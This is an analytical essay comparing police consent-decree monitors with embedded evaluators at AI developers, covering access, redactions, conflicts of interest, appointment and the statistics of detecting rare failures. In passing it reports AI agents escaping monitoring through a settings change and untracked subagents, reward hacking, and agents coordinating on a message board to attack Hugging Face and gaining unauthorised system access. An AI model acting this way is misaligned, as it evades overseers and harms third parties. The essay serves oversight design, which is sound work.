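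Oakland's city attorneys said only 10 of the 51 tasks remained. But the police were stalling on some of the most important, including tracking problem officers and reporting uses of force, according to Black America Web's *Oakland Police Reach Deal, Avoid Federal Takeover* (2012). Judge Thelton Henderson said he was "in disbelief" and threatened a federal takeover. In October 2012 the plaintiffs asked him to appoint a receiver, and the city did not dispute that it would fail without more help from the court.

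The two sides settled that December on a compliance director instead. The director could spend up to $250,000 at a time and could discipline, demote or remove the chief, subject to appeal to the judge. In February 2014 Henderson gave the post to Warshaw as well, because having two officials had duplicated work and proved expensive. Combining the roles made sense as a way to save money, but Warshaw was now directing reforms that he also graded.

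The stronger powers seemed to work at first. By mid-2015 Oakland was in full compliance with most of the tasks, and complaints and uses of force had fallen. Henderson ended monitoring of any task the police had satisfied for a year. Warshaw still feared that the department was aiming for technical compliance instead of lasting change.

Events soon supported him. In September 2016 the department disciplined twelve officers, and four faced criminal charges, over sexual and professional misconduct involving a minor. A court-appointed investigator found that the department's first inquiry had been wholly inadequate. Warshaw and the mayor had not learned of the allegations until March of that year. Even a monitor who could remove the chief could miss a serious scandal when the department failed to investigate it.

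In May 2022 Henderson's successor, Judge William Orrick, found substantial compliance and began a one-year trial period, after which oversight would end. Six months in, Warshaw reported that the police were again failing the task on handling complaints. He based this on two disciplinary matters the city had sent to outside lawyers. In 2023 the city fired its police chief, LeRonne Armstrong, after an investigation concluded that he had covered up officers' misconduct, which he denied. The trial period lasted more than four years.

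In May 2026 Warshaw reported that Oakland had complied with all 51 tasks. Orrick said it was the first time in 23 years and suggested that release was near. But Yassin (2026) writes in *Police Oversight Figures Share Recollections of OPD’s Troubling Past as They* that between May and September the police killed a suspect for the second time in 12 months and most of the department's helicopter pilots were indicted.

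Then, in September, Warshaw found that the department had fallen below its target of finishing 85% of serious misconduct investigations within 180 days. Some civil-rights groups asked Orrick to keep the case open for at least another year. A coalition of community leaders wanted oversight to end, arguing that the city could manage its own police (Lee, 2026, *Oakland leaders call for end to 23-year federal police oversight*). The Prescott Neighborhood Council had made a similar case to Orrick the year before in its *Rebuttal to CPA Case Management Statement* (2025), where it accused a police-accountability coalition of leaving critical facts out of the official record of progress.

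Orrick released the department on 29 September. He said it had achieved substantial compliance and that the court should "get out of the way", ABC News reported. The plaintiffs' lawyers pointed out the missed target but did not oppose the release. The police chief, James Beere, told Orrick that many of the late cases were complex police shootings.

The objectors had the better argument about timing. A period of sustained compliance is meant to reveal slips like this one, and Oakland had satisfied all 51 tasks together for only about four months. Slow investigations can also prevent discipline, because California law generally gives a department one year to notify an officer that it is proposed. But substantial compliance has never required perfection, and the plaintiffs' lawyers were ready for the case to end. After 23 years, it was also reasonable to doubt that the city would learn much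 from another year of oversight.

Oakland has local bodies to take over from its monitor. Voters created a civilian police commission in 2016, and in 2020 more than 81% backed a measure that strengthened the system and set up an independent inspector general. The city charter requires the inspector general to audit police compliance with the settlement's tasks. *Compliance Evaluation of the Oakland Police Department's Field Training Program* (Oakland Office of the Inspector General, 2023) was the first such check, published three years after the vote. John Burris, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, told the court that what mattered was whether the reforms stood "the test of time", and it is far too early to know whether these bodies will be enough.

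### Pittsburgh after release

Pittsburgh was the first city to sign a federal decree and provided the first evidence of what happens after one ends. The Vera Institute, a research organisation, studied the city's police for about a year from March 2003, six months after their release from the decree. The Justice Department paid for this evaluation of its own programme, but Davis and colleagues looked beyond official accounts. They sat in on command meetings, accompanied inspectors, surveyed more than 100 officers and interviewed about 400 residents.

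They found the reforms intact. The centrepiece was a computerised early-warning system that compared each officer with similar officers on measures such as use of force, searches and complaints. The decree required the system to track 14 measures, and the department had added four. At quarterly meetings the chief, Robert McNeilly, questioned commanders about officers the system had flagged. The department had also turned the monitor's inspection team into a permanent unit, which checked about a fifth of the personnel files at each station every quarter.

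All this survived a severe budget crisis. The city laid off more than 100 officers in 2003, though it later rehired most of them. It also stopped paying outside experts to teach courses, so the department ran the required training itself.

There were warning signs, though. Many officers resented the decree, and the union had resisted it throughout. The city had given the monitor figures on force, stops and searches but refused to give them to residents, telling community groups they would not be able to interpret them. In the area surveyed, the share of Black residents who thought excessive force was common rose from 60% in 2002 to 70% in 2003.

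A year was too short a test. Chanin followed Pittsburgh for another decade and compared it with Washington and Cincinnati.

| City | Oversight ended | Complaints | Use of force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2002 | Yearly average up 48% in the six years after release | Yearly average up 38% from 2003–05 to 2006–12 |
| Washington | 2008 | Up 38% in 2008 and another 18% in 2009 | Fell in 2008 and 2009, stayed flat, then rose 23% in 2012 |
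| Cincinnati | 2007 | Excessive-force allegations down 36% from 2006 to 2012 | Down 46% from 2002 to 2012 |

In Pittsburgh, officers faced less discipline even as complaints against them rose. Two episodes also damaged public confidence. The police arrested several hundred protesters at the G-20 summit in 2009, and a few months later three undercover officers allegedly beat Jordan Miles, a Black high-school student, while arresting him. PublicSource reported that Witold Walczak of the American Civil Liberties Union, who had helped bring the original case, saw "a good amount of backsliding".

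Complaints in Pittsburgh were already rising while the decree was in effect, so its end cannot explain the whole increase. Chanin had no count of how often officers used force before 2003 and could not say whether they used it more after the decree than during it.

Washington's record is mixed. More than 90 of its police officers were arrested between 2009 and 2012, and complaints jumped. Simpler ways to complain might explain a gradual rise in the early years of reform, but they are unlikely to explain a jump after the reform period. However, payouts in lawsuits over use of force, excluding those from mass protests, kept falling after oversight ended.

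Cincinnati did best. Its excessive-force complaints fell even though the reforms had made filing easier by allowing complaints by phone, by email or anonymously. Crime was fairly stable over the same decade, so it does not explain the fall in the use of force.

Three cities are too few to show how often reforms fade. Eleven departments had completed their agreements by then, and Chanin used these three because the other eight would not or could not supply data. Departments with something to hide may have been the least willing to do so. Reporters looked at more places and, according to PublicSource's summary, found that use of force had increased at five of ten departments during or after oversight. Six others had too little data to judge. Walker reviewed the published evaluations and found that decrees had generally achieved significant reforms, with some erosion in certain departments.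 This summarises the research fairly, though there is little of it.

### Seattle's long exit

A police department can fall out of compliance while it waits for oversight to end, as Seattle's did. In January 2018 Judge James Robart found that the city had complied with its decree, which started a two-year period in which it had to keep complying. The following year he ruled that it had partly fallen out of compliance, because a new contract with the police union had weakened the system for disciplining officers. In May 2020 the city and the Justice Department asked him to end much of the decree. The city withdrew the request within weeks, after its police used tear gas and other weapons on people protesting the murder of George Floyd. Robart ended the case in September 2025.

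Rosenthal, writing four years before that, judged that the reforms to the use of force, stops and force investigations were sustainable. He was less sure that the department's culture had changed or that it would keep the reforms going. Seattle had prepared for the monitor's departure by creating an inspector general and making its community police commission permanent in 2017. Pittsburgh's experience suggests that it will take years of data to tell whether Rosenthal's doubts were justified.

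### Why some reforms last

Written policies, training courses and computer systems seem to survive best after the monitor leaves, at least at first, because they stay in place unless someone decides to drop them. Discipline and restraint in the use of force are easier to lose, because they depend on supervisors choosing to act every day. Washington's police department still had its early-warning system while its officers were being arrested in large numbers. Such a system can flag an officer, but a commander has to act on the warning.

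Leadership is the most common explanation for what happened in Pittsburgh. McNeilly ran the police throughout the decree and for more than three years afterwards. In January 2006 a new mayor, Bob O'Connor, appointed a different chief and turned down McNeilly's offer to explain what he had done to comply with the decree. One of the chiefs who followed, Nathan Harper, later went to prison for corruption and tax offences. Police used less force in McNeilly's last three years than in the seven after he left, which fits the explanation but does not prove it, since the city's politics and finances changed too.

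Reform that depends on one chief is fragile. Oakland's police department has had 16 heads since the oversight began, and it has made progress and then lost it.

Money probably mattered less than leadership. Pittsburgh's reforms survived the layoffs of 2003 but weakened later, under different leaders. A budget crisis can still damage reforms more slowly by leaving supervisors with too many officers to watch, an effect the studies did not measure.

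A strong local overseer may be the best way to protect reforms when the chief or mayor changes, but Pittsburgh's was weak. A judge ruled in 2002 that the city's civilian review board could not compel officers to testify. When the board tried to investigate the G-20 arrests, Mayor Luke Ravenstahl went to court to keep the documents from it and then replaced five of its seven members. Cincinnati's reforms created a new complaints agency, which kept investigating and publishing its figures after the monitor left.

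Unlike most cities, Cincinnati also negotiated a private settlement with community groups and the police union alongside its federal agreement. The settlement changed how officers fought crime as well as how they used force. Officers and residents therefore had a stake in the plan from the start, whereas in Pittsburgh the union had no part in the negotiations. Chanin suggests union support, community support and the strength of the complaints agency as possible reasons for Cincinnati's success but does not test them.

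Arizona's juvenile prisons also got worse at suicide prevention and education, two of the reform's main concerns, after federal control ended in 2007. Chanin argues that when oversight ends suddenly, a department concludes that it need not pay further attention, and recommends periodic outside checks after release. New Jersey set up a state office to keep watching its state police. Such checks would cost far less than a full monitorship. Pittsburgh's decline took a long time to become clear, which is a good reason to continue the checks for more than a year or two.

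### When the enforcer withdraws

A monitorship can also end, or never begin, because the government drops the case it brought. The Justice Department investigated the Louisville police after officers killed Breonna Taylor, and the Minneapolis police after the murder of George Floyd. It reported a pattern of unlawful policing in Louisville in March 2023 and in Minneapolis that June. Both cities agreed to decrees, which the department filed in court in the last weeks of the Biden administration. No judge had approved either decree when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025.

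On 21 May 2025 the department asked the courts to dismiss both cases. It said the lawsuits relied on flawed methods and incomplete data and wrongly treated statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination. Harmeet Dhillon, the head of the Civil Rights Division, argued that such decrees take control of the police away from local communities. The department also closed investigations of several other police forces and retracted its findings about them.

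The complaint about local control is serious, and many police chiefs and unions share it. But it didn't fit these two cases well, because the elected leaders of both cities had agreed to the decrees.

In Minneapolis, Judge Paul Magnuson dismissed the case within a week and wrote that he had grave misgivings about whether the decree would serve the public interest. In Louisville, Judge Benjamin Beaton also dismissed the case, but not until the end of the year. Neither city was yet under an enforceable order, and a judge has little basis for forcing a plaintiff to continue a lawsuit.

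A signed decree is harder to abandon because a judge can refuse to end it. The judge in Cleveland could delay a joint request to end the city's decree, and Judge Snow could reject Maricopa County's request for release even when the Justice Department supported the county. The department's retreat still weakens a signed decree, because judges rely on the opposing side to object when a city fails to meet the terms.

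Minneapolis kept a monitor because the state had also brought a case against it. The Minnesota Department of Human Rights had investigated the police separately after Floyd's murder and in April 2022 found a pattern of race discrimination. The city settled with the department in 2023, and a state judge approved the agreement that July. It provides for an independent evaluator, and Effective Law Enforcement for All won that role in 2024. The federal dismissal could not affect this agreement, because the state case had a different plaintiff, rested on state law and was before a different court.

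The state agreement does not replace all the federal reforms the city lost. The federal findings also covered the rights of protesters and journalists and the treatment of people with behavioural health disabilities, which the state's race discrimination case was not designed to address. Mayor Jacob Frey promised to carry out the federal reforms anyway.

Louisville had no state case to fall back on. On the day the Justice Department withdrew, Mayor Craig Greenberg announced a local reform plan with an outside monitor hired by the city. The monitor can inspect and publish as much as the city allows, but no judge oversees the plan, so a later mayor could cancel it without court approval.

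## Which features would work inside an AI company?

The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI are in much the same position as Louisville's monitor. They can inspect what the company has agreed to show them, and a later chief executive could end the arrangement without a judge's approval. Police monitorships have six features that could strengthen the evaluators' position, some of which would need only a better contract and others a law.

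Two proposed designs go further than the OpenAI agreements. Charnock and colleagues, mostly at the research institute GovAI, want evaluators to stay inside a developer continuously. Apollo Research would base each assessment on the developer's safety claims, which evaluators would try to verify or disprove.

### Access that someone else enforces

Maricopa County's monitor was entitled to see whatever he reasonably considered necessary, and when he found hidden hard drives, a judge sent marshals to collect them. METR's access at Anthropic sounds almost as wide, but no judge or regulator supervises it. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, says that METR's team has company laptops, office space and internal tools, roughly matching what Anthropic's own risk assessors have, and that Anthropic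 encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues.

Charnock and colleagues propose that the developer grant any request for more information unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and that it tell the evaluator why. In Maricopa County, a judge could decide whether the sheriff's reason for withholding a document was good enough. Under the GovAI design, an evaluator who gets a bad reason can take the matter to the company's board or another oversight body. Once the practice had matured, a government body would hear about particularly serious concerns, but only after the company's own governance had failed to deal with them.

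A board can overrule managers, but it is part of the organisation under review. A law could let a court or an agency settle disputed requests instead. As Charnock and colleagues point out, federal law already provides for onsite inspection of nuclear plants, banks and meat producers. Until such a law exists for AI, a developer could agree in its contract with the evaluators to binding arbitration within a few days, and promise not to end their access during a dispute. An arbitrator couldn't send marshals to enforce a ruling, but a company that ignored one would be openly breaking its contract.

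Evaluators also need enough time. Police monitors return for years, whereas Apollo has four months at OpenAI and Transluce has six weeks. Charnock and colleagues want a continuous presence because developers keep changing the systems that monitor their agents, so findings go out of date. They accept periodic reviews, with extra ones after serious incidents, only as a stopgap. A continuous presence would also achieve much of what the Maricopa monitor's unannounced visits do, since the company would have no chance to tidy up before an inspection.

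### Raw records and private conversations

Cleveland's monitors had to watch the footage before they could rely on officers' written reasons for a stop. METR's first visit to Anthropic is a good argument for checking AI companies' written accounts directly too, because it found two gaps in monitoring that a reader of Anthropic's policies would probably not have learned about. The evaluator found it "relatively simple" to change a setting so that an agent's activity no longer registered as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Because of a bug, the monitoring also missed calls from subagents, the helpers that an agent starts to do part of its task.

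The Cleveland team also checked whether commanders dealt with the violations they found. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR's account of its visit does not mention a comparable check. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to find out how many of the monitoring system's warnings are discarded by software before a person sees them, how quickly staff review the rest, and what happened after past warnings. This should be a priority, because warnings don't protect anyone unless someone reads them.

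Evaluators may have fuller records than police monitors, because officers decide whether to report their own use of force, while software can record an AI agent's actions automatically. But reviewing so many records is expensive. METR and Redwood Research had to examine roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries at OpenAI, and the AI tools they used cost about $400,000. Oakland paid that much for about five months of police oversight. If an agreement gives evaluators access to the records but no computing budget, most of the records could go unread.

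Private interviews would be harder to secure than records. In Maricopa County, a captain gave the monitor's team a false answer with the office's lawyer beside him. OpenAI approves in advance which employees may talk to Apollo. The AI Evaluator Forum calls instead for "candid and direct one-on-one communication with relevant staff". Charnock and colleagues suggest asking technical staff whether they expect current alignment methods to remain reliable over the next three, six and twelve months. Monitors could not get this judgment from logs, and employees may not give it frankly in front of a manager.

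To match the best police practice, evaluators would need to choose whom they interview and speak to them alone. The company should also promise not to punish honest answers. In its letter, the forum asks companies not to retaliate against evaluators but does not mention the employees who talk to them. The Maricopa order had the same gap. OpenAI's employees have had more reason to want such protection since the October dismissals. OpenAI requires Apollo to confirm what staff say before publishing it. This rule would do less harm if Apollo could get the records it needs for confirmation without OpenAI's permission.

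### Methods settled in advance

Chicago's lawyers complained that their monitor changed the tests after the city had submitted its evidence, whereas Maricopa's monitor had to send both sides the method for each audit 30 days ahead. Apollo's design provides similar notice. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), published six weeks before Apollo announced the OpenAI pilot, sets out four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence. These match the four questions in the pilot, so OpenAI knows in outline what Apollo will examine, much as a city knows the paragraphs of its decree.

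One claim is that a model never attempted subversion while in use inside the company. This is much stricter than a typical decree paragraph. A police department can pass with 95% of its files in order, but a single attempt would disprove this claim, and no sample could prove it. Apollo therefore needs to state beforehand how widely it will search and what it will count as an attempt. Another claim relies on "strong" tests, and the meaning of "strong" is as open to argument as the meaning of "thorough" in decrees that require thorough police investigations.

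The choice of test matters as much as the pass mark. Charnock and colleagues describe Hacker-Opus, an Anthropic model that had learned to seek rewards. Anthropic's automated tests did not detect severe misalignment, yet the model was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. An evaluator who had agreed in advance to rely on those tests would have passed the model.

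Evaluators cannot publish everything beforehand, because a developer could train its model to pass a test it had seen. They could publish the questions they want to answer, the access they need and the result that would count as failure, and leave the test materials sealed with someone outside the company so that a later team could repeat the work. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

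Police monitors are not allowed to add requirements to a decree. AI evaluators should have more freedom, since nobody has a complete list of what can go wrong. Charnock and colleagues want them to look for "unknown unknowns". A sensible agreement would specify the tests for the main claims and reserve some time for open-ended searching.

Someone also has to decide what a developer must achieve. In police monitorships, a judge approves the decree that a department must meet, but AI evaluators mostly test a company's claims about itself. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares three proposals for national rules. Under Anthropic's proposal and a draft bill called the Great American AI Act, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would set the safety outcomes. Under OpenAI's, the center would set only the auditing method. Fathom promotes private verification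 and so has a stake in the debate, but it is right to prefer set outcomes, because without them a company could pass even a perfectly designed audit with safety goals that are too low.

### Reports the company cannot soften

Police monitors publish regular reports, and in Maricopa County the judge and both sides receive the full text even when the public version is redacted. Anthropic has given up the right to block METR's reports. According to Сизов, Anthropic can still require redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

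METR used a similar device in its spring report on four companies. It told readers that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. All evaluators should include such a statement, because it is easy to include and warns readers when something is missing. But it does not give them the missing evidence, as readers of METR's November review found.

Charnock and colleagues recommend a detailed public report at least every quarter, twice as often as Chicago's monitor reports. It would set out the evidence, the limits of the work and any recommendations the developer had not yet acted on, and the developer would publish its plans in reply. The list of unmet recommendations would be especially useful, because readers could see when a problem kept recurring.

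The main missing feature is an outside reader who can restore deleted text. The AI Evaluator Forum would put a time limit on the redaction process and let evaluators speak to the board without managers filtering what they say. A law could go further by requiring evaluators to file the unredacted report with a government office that could overrule redactions outside the agreed categories.

### Payment, conflicts and rotation

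A city under a decree pays its monitor but cannot choose the monitor alone, and in Oakland the money went through a court account. AI developers choose their evaluators and sometimes pay them. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that on 18 September Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will fund the work directly. It acknowledged that pooled or government money would be better but said neither existed yet.

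Accenture is also Anthropic's largest user of Claude Code, so it fails the AI Evaluator Forum's condition that evaluators do no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may still do competent work, but a critical report would put a valuable business relationship at risk.

The forum's standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1, has gaps too. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) noticed that it asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor, but not whether they recently did or hope to soon. One person who worked on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job at Anthropic, and the answer on the form was still "No". Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for this, so METR did not hide it. Another contributor had recently left OpenAI when METR produced a report that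 covered the company.

Scientific journals and medical associations have simple rules for conflicts of interest. *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Two American heart associations let a panel member with a relevant tie join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects. The second rule would suit AI evaluation, where many experts have worked for a developer. A former OpenAI employee could explain how the systems work and leave the conclusions to others. Apollo Research is already stricter about money and excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it.

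Some ties are harder to classify. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, invested in Goodfire in 2025, and OpenAI chose Goodfire as an assessor the following year. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not rule the company out. Nothing suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI also reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down.

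Evaluators that avoid company fees can still have other ties to the industry. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces much of the field's funding to charities linked to effective altruism, a movement with many supporters in AI, and finds the same people on several organisations' boards. This is evidence of close ties but does not show that evaluators have softened their findings, and METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's reasoning. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest. Detroit's police monitor was found to have had a relationship with the mayor, which a disclosure form covering only money would have missed.

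Rotating evaluators would help prevent them from growing too close to a company, but few organisations could replace them. Evaluators would probably have to move between rival developers, and each developer would worry about its secrets. Charnock and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods to protect those secrets, but long ones would make rotation harder. Replacing some of the team each year may be the best compromise until the field grows.

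### Who should appoint the evaluators?

Leicht, who writes about AI policy, wants the US government to secure access for outside evaluators so they can investigate incidents and continuously monitor companies' safety practices. Leicht argues that the government lacks the necessary expertise and that its agencies are fighting over control of AI policy. An outside organisation could work for whichever agency wins. Evaluators also already know the companies' staff, and Leicht thinks sending them in is less intrusive than placing government officials inside private firms.

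Leicht accepts that familiarity can lead to capture but expects the danger to shrink once companies can no longer refuse evaluation. The police record supports this, since Sheriff Arpaio's monitor did not need the sheriff to invite him back.

The weaker part of the plan is how it would start. Because Leicht doubts that Congress will act in time, a White House official would call a company and ask it to admit the evaluators. That might work as long as the company feared the White House and the White House cared about the result. Some early police agreements were also very informal, and nobody followed them up.

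The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed private organisations to audit how they manage risk and report to federal overseers. A supportive opinion article in Fortune (2026) notes that public companies do not decide whether their own accounts deserve a clean audit. However, public companies do generally hire their own auditors.

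The Institute for Law and AI objects to this feature in an essay first published in AI Frontiers as *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Developers would typically select and pay their verifiers, who would then have a financial reason to be lenient. The institute would instead require developers to carry liability insurance, because an insurer that was too lenient with a company would lose its own money when something went wrong.

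| Arrangement | Who chooses the overseer | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Police decree | A judge, usually on both sides' recommendation | The city |
| Embedded evaluators in 2026 | The developer | Varies; Anthropic pays Accenture, and Transluce takes no fee |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer, from a licensed group | The developer |
| Leicht's plan | The government | Open; government contracts are one possibility |
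| Compulsory insurance | The insurer, which the developer picks | The developer, through premiums |

Leicht and the institute are worried about different kinds of pressure. A company with a legal duty to accept oversight could still hire the most lenient verifier on the list. Licensing sets a minimum standard, but verifiers would still compete above it for the developers' business. Insurance deals with the incentive more directly, but an insurer cares about losses it might have to pay, so it has less reason to worry about a disaster large enough to bankrupt it anyway, or about harm that no court would trace to the developer.

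In the arrangement closest to a police decree, developers would pay a fee into a public fund, and a public body would assign evaluators from a licensed group for fixed terms. A developer could object to an evaluator's conflict of interest but could not choose the evaluator. The fund would also provide the pooled money that Anthropic said it would prefer. The public body could still change its position after an election, as the Justice Department did over Louisville and Minneapolis. Minneapolis kept its monitor because the state had a separate case, which is a reason not to leave AI oversight entirely to the federal government.

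State laws differ, but so far they mostly let developers choose their own auditors. Illinois's SB 315 requires each large developer to "retain a third party" as its auditor. In spring 2026, Connecticut passed a pilot that lets its consumer-protection department approve up to five verifiers, whose certification would help a company in court without fully shielding it from liability. Virginia has ordered a study.

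Whether California has adopted private verifiers is less clear. Leicht lists it among the states that have, but the institute reports that SB 813, which would have shielded developers from liability if they met an accredited private organisation's standards, failed in the 2026 session. Both could be right if the state passed a different law.

### Earning release

Police departments have to meet a monitorship's requirements before it ends, but the OpenAI pilots are scheduled to end in the spring, whatever the evaluators find.

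The continuous presence that Charnock and colleagues want would avoid this, but their main recommendations include no test for scaling it back. A developer with a long clean record would reasonably ask for one. For example, evaluators could check an area less often after four consecutive quarterly reports with no serious recommendation outstanding there. A serious incident would bring back the full review. Police decrees already allow departments to be released from oversight one section at a time.

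Charnock and colleagues would also have each developer make one senior employee formally accountable for responding to the findings. That makes clear who is responsible, but the arrangement could weaken when that person leaves, as Pittsburgh's reforms did after the departure of the police chief who had built them. A permanent internal audit team would be safer. It could report to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, the two oversight bodies that Charnock and colleagues name, so that the managers under review would not control its budget.

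An AI company's audit team could regularly sample its agents' transcripts, as Pittsburgh's inspection unit did with personnel files, and rerun the outside evaluators' tests on each new model. Outsiders should still return to check the team's work for several years. Pittsburgh looked healthy one year after its decree ended, so a good early result may not show that improvements will last.

### A missing training log

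Suppose a Transluce evaluator at OpenAI reads transcripts from an unreleased model and notices that reward hacking became much more common halfway through training. The evaluator asks for the log of what OpenAI changed that week. OpenAI refuses because the log would reveal how it trains its models.

Under the current agreement, Transluce can take the dispute to the Safety and Security Committee, though the dispute uses up part of its six weeks. If the committee sides with OpenAI, Transluce has to finish without the log. It can publish that it asked for the log and OpenAI refused, but it cannot publish results about internal-only models. The committee will therefore know about the rise in reward hacking that made the log important, but the public will not.

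Suppose a law gave evaluators the access that Maricopa's monitor had. OpenAI could still object, but it would have to describe the log to a judge and defend its objection. The judge could read the log in private and let the evaluator use it under a duty of confidentiality. This would meet most of OpenAI's concern, which is that the log might leak. The judge could also order OpenAI to preserve every copy. Staff might delete the log anyway, as Maricopa deputies apparently did with their videos, but they and their managers would risk being held in contempt.

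A court might be too slow. A dispute as long as the one over Chicago's camera policy would outlast Transluce's visit, and OpenAI might release the model before the judge ruled. The law would therefore need to set a short deadline for rulings and extend the assessment while the evaluators waited. A regulator could act faster if the law let it order disclosure first and hear the company's appeal afterwards. Neither a court nor a regulator could obtain a log that OpenAI had never kept, so the law would also have to specify which training records a developer must keep, and for how long.

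## Which features would fail there, and why?

Even if a law gave an evaluator the missing training log, an AI developer would still differ from a police department. Police monitors judge people whose habits change slowly, using rules that courts have applied for decades. They read records that others can also read, and the department cannot dismiss them. Each of these conditions is weaker or absent at an AI company.

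### Standards that the company writes

A consent decree begins with an allegation that a police department broke the law. Courts had ruled on unreasonable searches and excessive force long before Pittsburgh signed the first decree, so cities and the Justice Department don't have to settle whether such conduct is wrong and mostly argue about what officers did and how to stop it.

No similar body of law tells an AI developer how much risk of sabotage is too much, or how closely it must watch its own agents. Developers mostly set these limits themselves. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had chosen that threshold, and no judge was overseeing its response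 to the finding. A company can also change an inconvenient threshold itself, whereas a city needs the court's approval to change its decree.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors check developers against regulations and industry best practice as well as the developers' own policies. A company could then no longer pass an audit just by promising little. But the regulations are thin, and best practice in this industry is largely whatever a handful of companies already do.

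Police decrees have always included requirements that go beyond settled law. Many require force review boards, for example, because the parties expect them to prevent violations. A regulator could similarly derive duties on containment and record-keeping from the incidents of 2026, much as Justice Department lawyers derive a decree from a series of bad stops. Charnock and colleagues note that after the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the production systems of three organisations during tests, and a Meta model reportedly compromised another company's systems. This approach works only for failures that have already happened. For a danger such as a model sabotaging its successor, somebody has to set the standard by judgement, and the company will be able to argue that it is arbitrary.

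### Models that change before the report appears

Chicago's monitor reports twice a year, and the decrees that ended in 2025 had lasted ten years or more. A late finding about a police department is usually still useful because most of the same officers and supervisors are still there. An AI developer, however, may have replaced the model by the time a finding arrives. METR's *Updates* list a review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 on 12 March 2026 and a pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, just over six months later, which is little more than one of Chicago's reporting periods.

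METR's reports also lag. Its spring study of four companies covered the month to 16 March and came out on 19 May. By then its findings may already have been too reassuring, because METR expected agents to become substantially better within months at keeping a rogue deployment running. The review of Anthropic's July models appeared 16 weeks after the date it assessed. Alongside it, METR published an assessment of the situation in October, which made up for the delay but took extra work. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

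Evaluators can avoid much of this problem by assessing the company instead of each model. METR designed its spring study that way so that it could repeat the study periodically, regardless of what the companies had released. How quickly staff review warnings and how willing managers are to hear bad news may change no faster at an AI company than in a police department, so a ten-year decree covering those matters would not be absurd.

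Brundage and colleagues propose periodic, in-depth reviews of governance and safety culture, with an additional review after a major release or serious incident and automated checks for fast-changing settings. Evaluators would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse when those assumptions no longer held. For example, an evaluator might approve a monitoring system only for as long as the company's agents ran on the same software. Police monitors have never needed to put such expiry dates on their findings. The scheme convincingly addresses the problem of pace, provided there are enough evaluators to carry it out.

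### Counting rare failures

Police officers use force often enough for a monitor to measure compliance by sampling files. If the pass mark is 95%, the monitor only has to tell whether the failure rate exceeds 5%, and a few hundred files are usually enough. An AI developer's worst failures should almost never happen, and a single one could be a disaster. Apollo Research wants developers to state that their models never attempted subversion during internal use. Sampling cannot prove that, though a sample with no attempts can set an upper limit on how common they are.

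Suppose that every agent run has the same small chance *p* of a serious failure and that the runs are independent, meaning that one failure does not make another more likely. The chance that *n* runs are all clean is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a given rate with 95% confidence, the evaluator needs enough clean runs that, at that rate, such a record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

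The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. So *n* is about 3/*p*, and *n* clean checks give an upper bound of about 3/*n* on the failure rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean checks needed | Reading time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 (a 95% pass mark) | About 60 | 10 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 500 hours |
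| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | 50,000 hours |

METR had 35 staff in August 2026. Reading 300,000 runs would occupy all of them for more than eight months, and they would have to start again with the next model. Even then, the result might not reassure anyone, because if a company's agents carried out a million tasks a week, a failure rate just under 1 in 100,000 would still mean almost ten serious failures a week. If the evaluator found one failure, the ceiling on the failure rate would rise to about 4.7/*n*, and the evaluator would have to read roughly 475,000 runs to rule out the same rate.

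The assumption of independence is also doubtful. About 1,200 of the agents in OpenAI's July tests found a shared message board, and some 700 of those went on to join the attack on Hugging Face, many because others were already there. If runs come in groups of 100 that all behave alike, 300,000 clean runs count as only 3,000 independent checks, and the ceiling rises to 1 in 1,000. Reviewers also miss failures, and if they notice only half, they need twice as many clean checks to support the same ceiling.

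Evaluators can learn more by testing the safeguards. They could plant 300 staged violations among a company's ordinary agent traffic and see how many its monitoring catches. If it catches all 300, the evaluators can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 100 violations of that kind. METR did related exercises on its visits to Anthropic and OpenAI, but it looked for weaknesses and did not estimate a miss rate.

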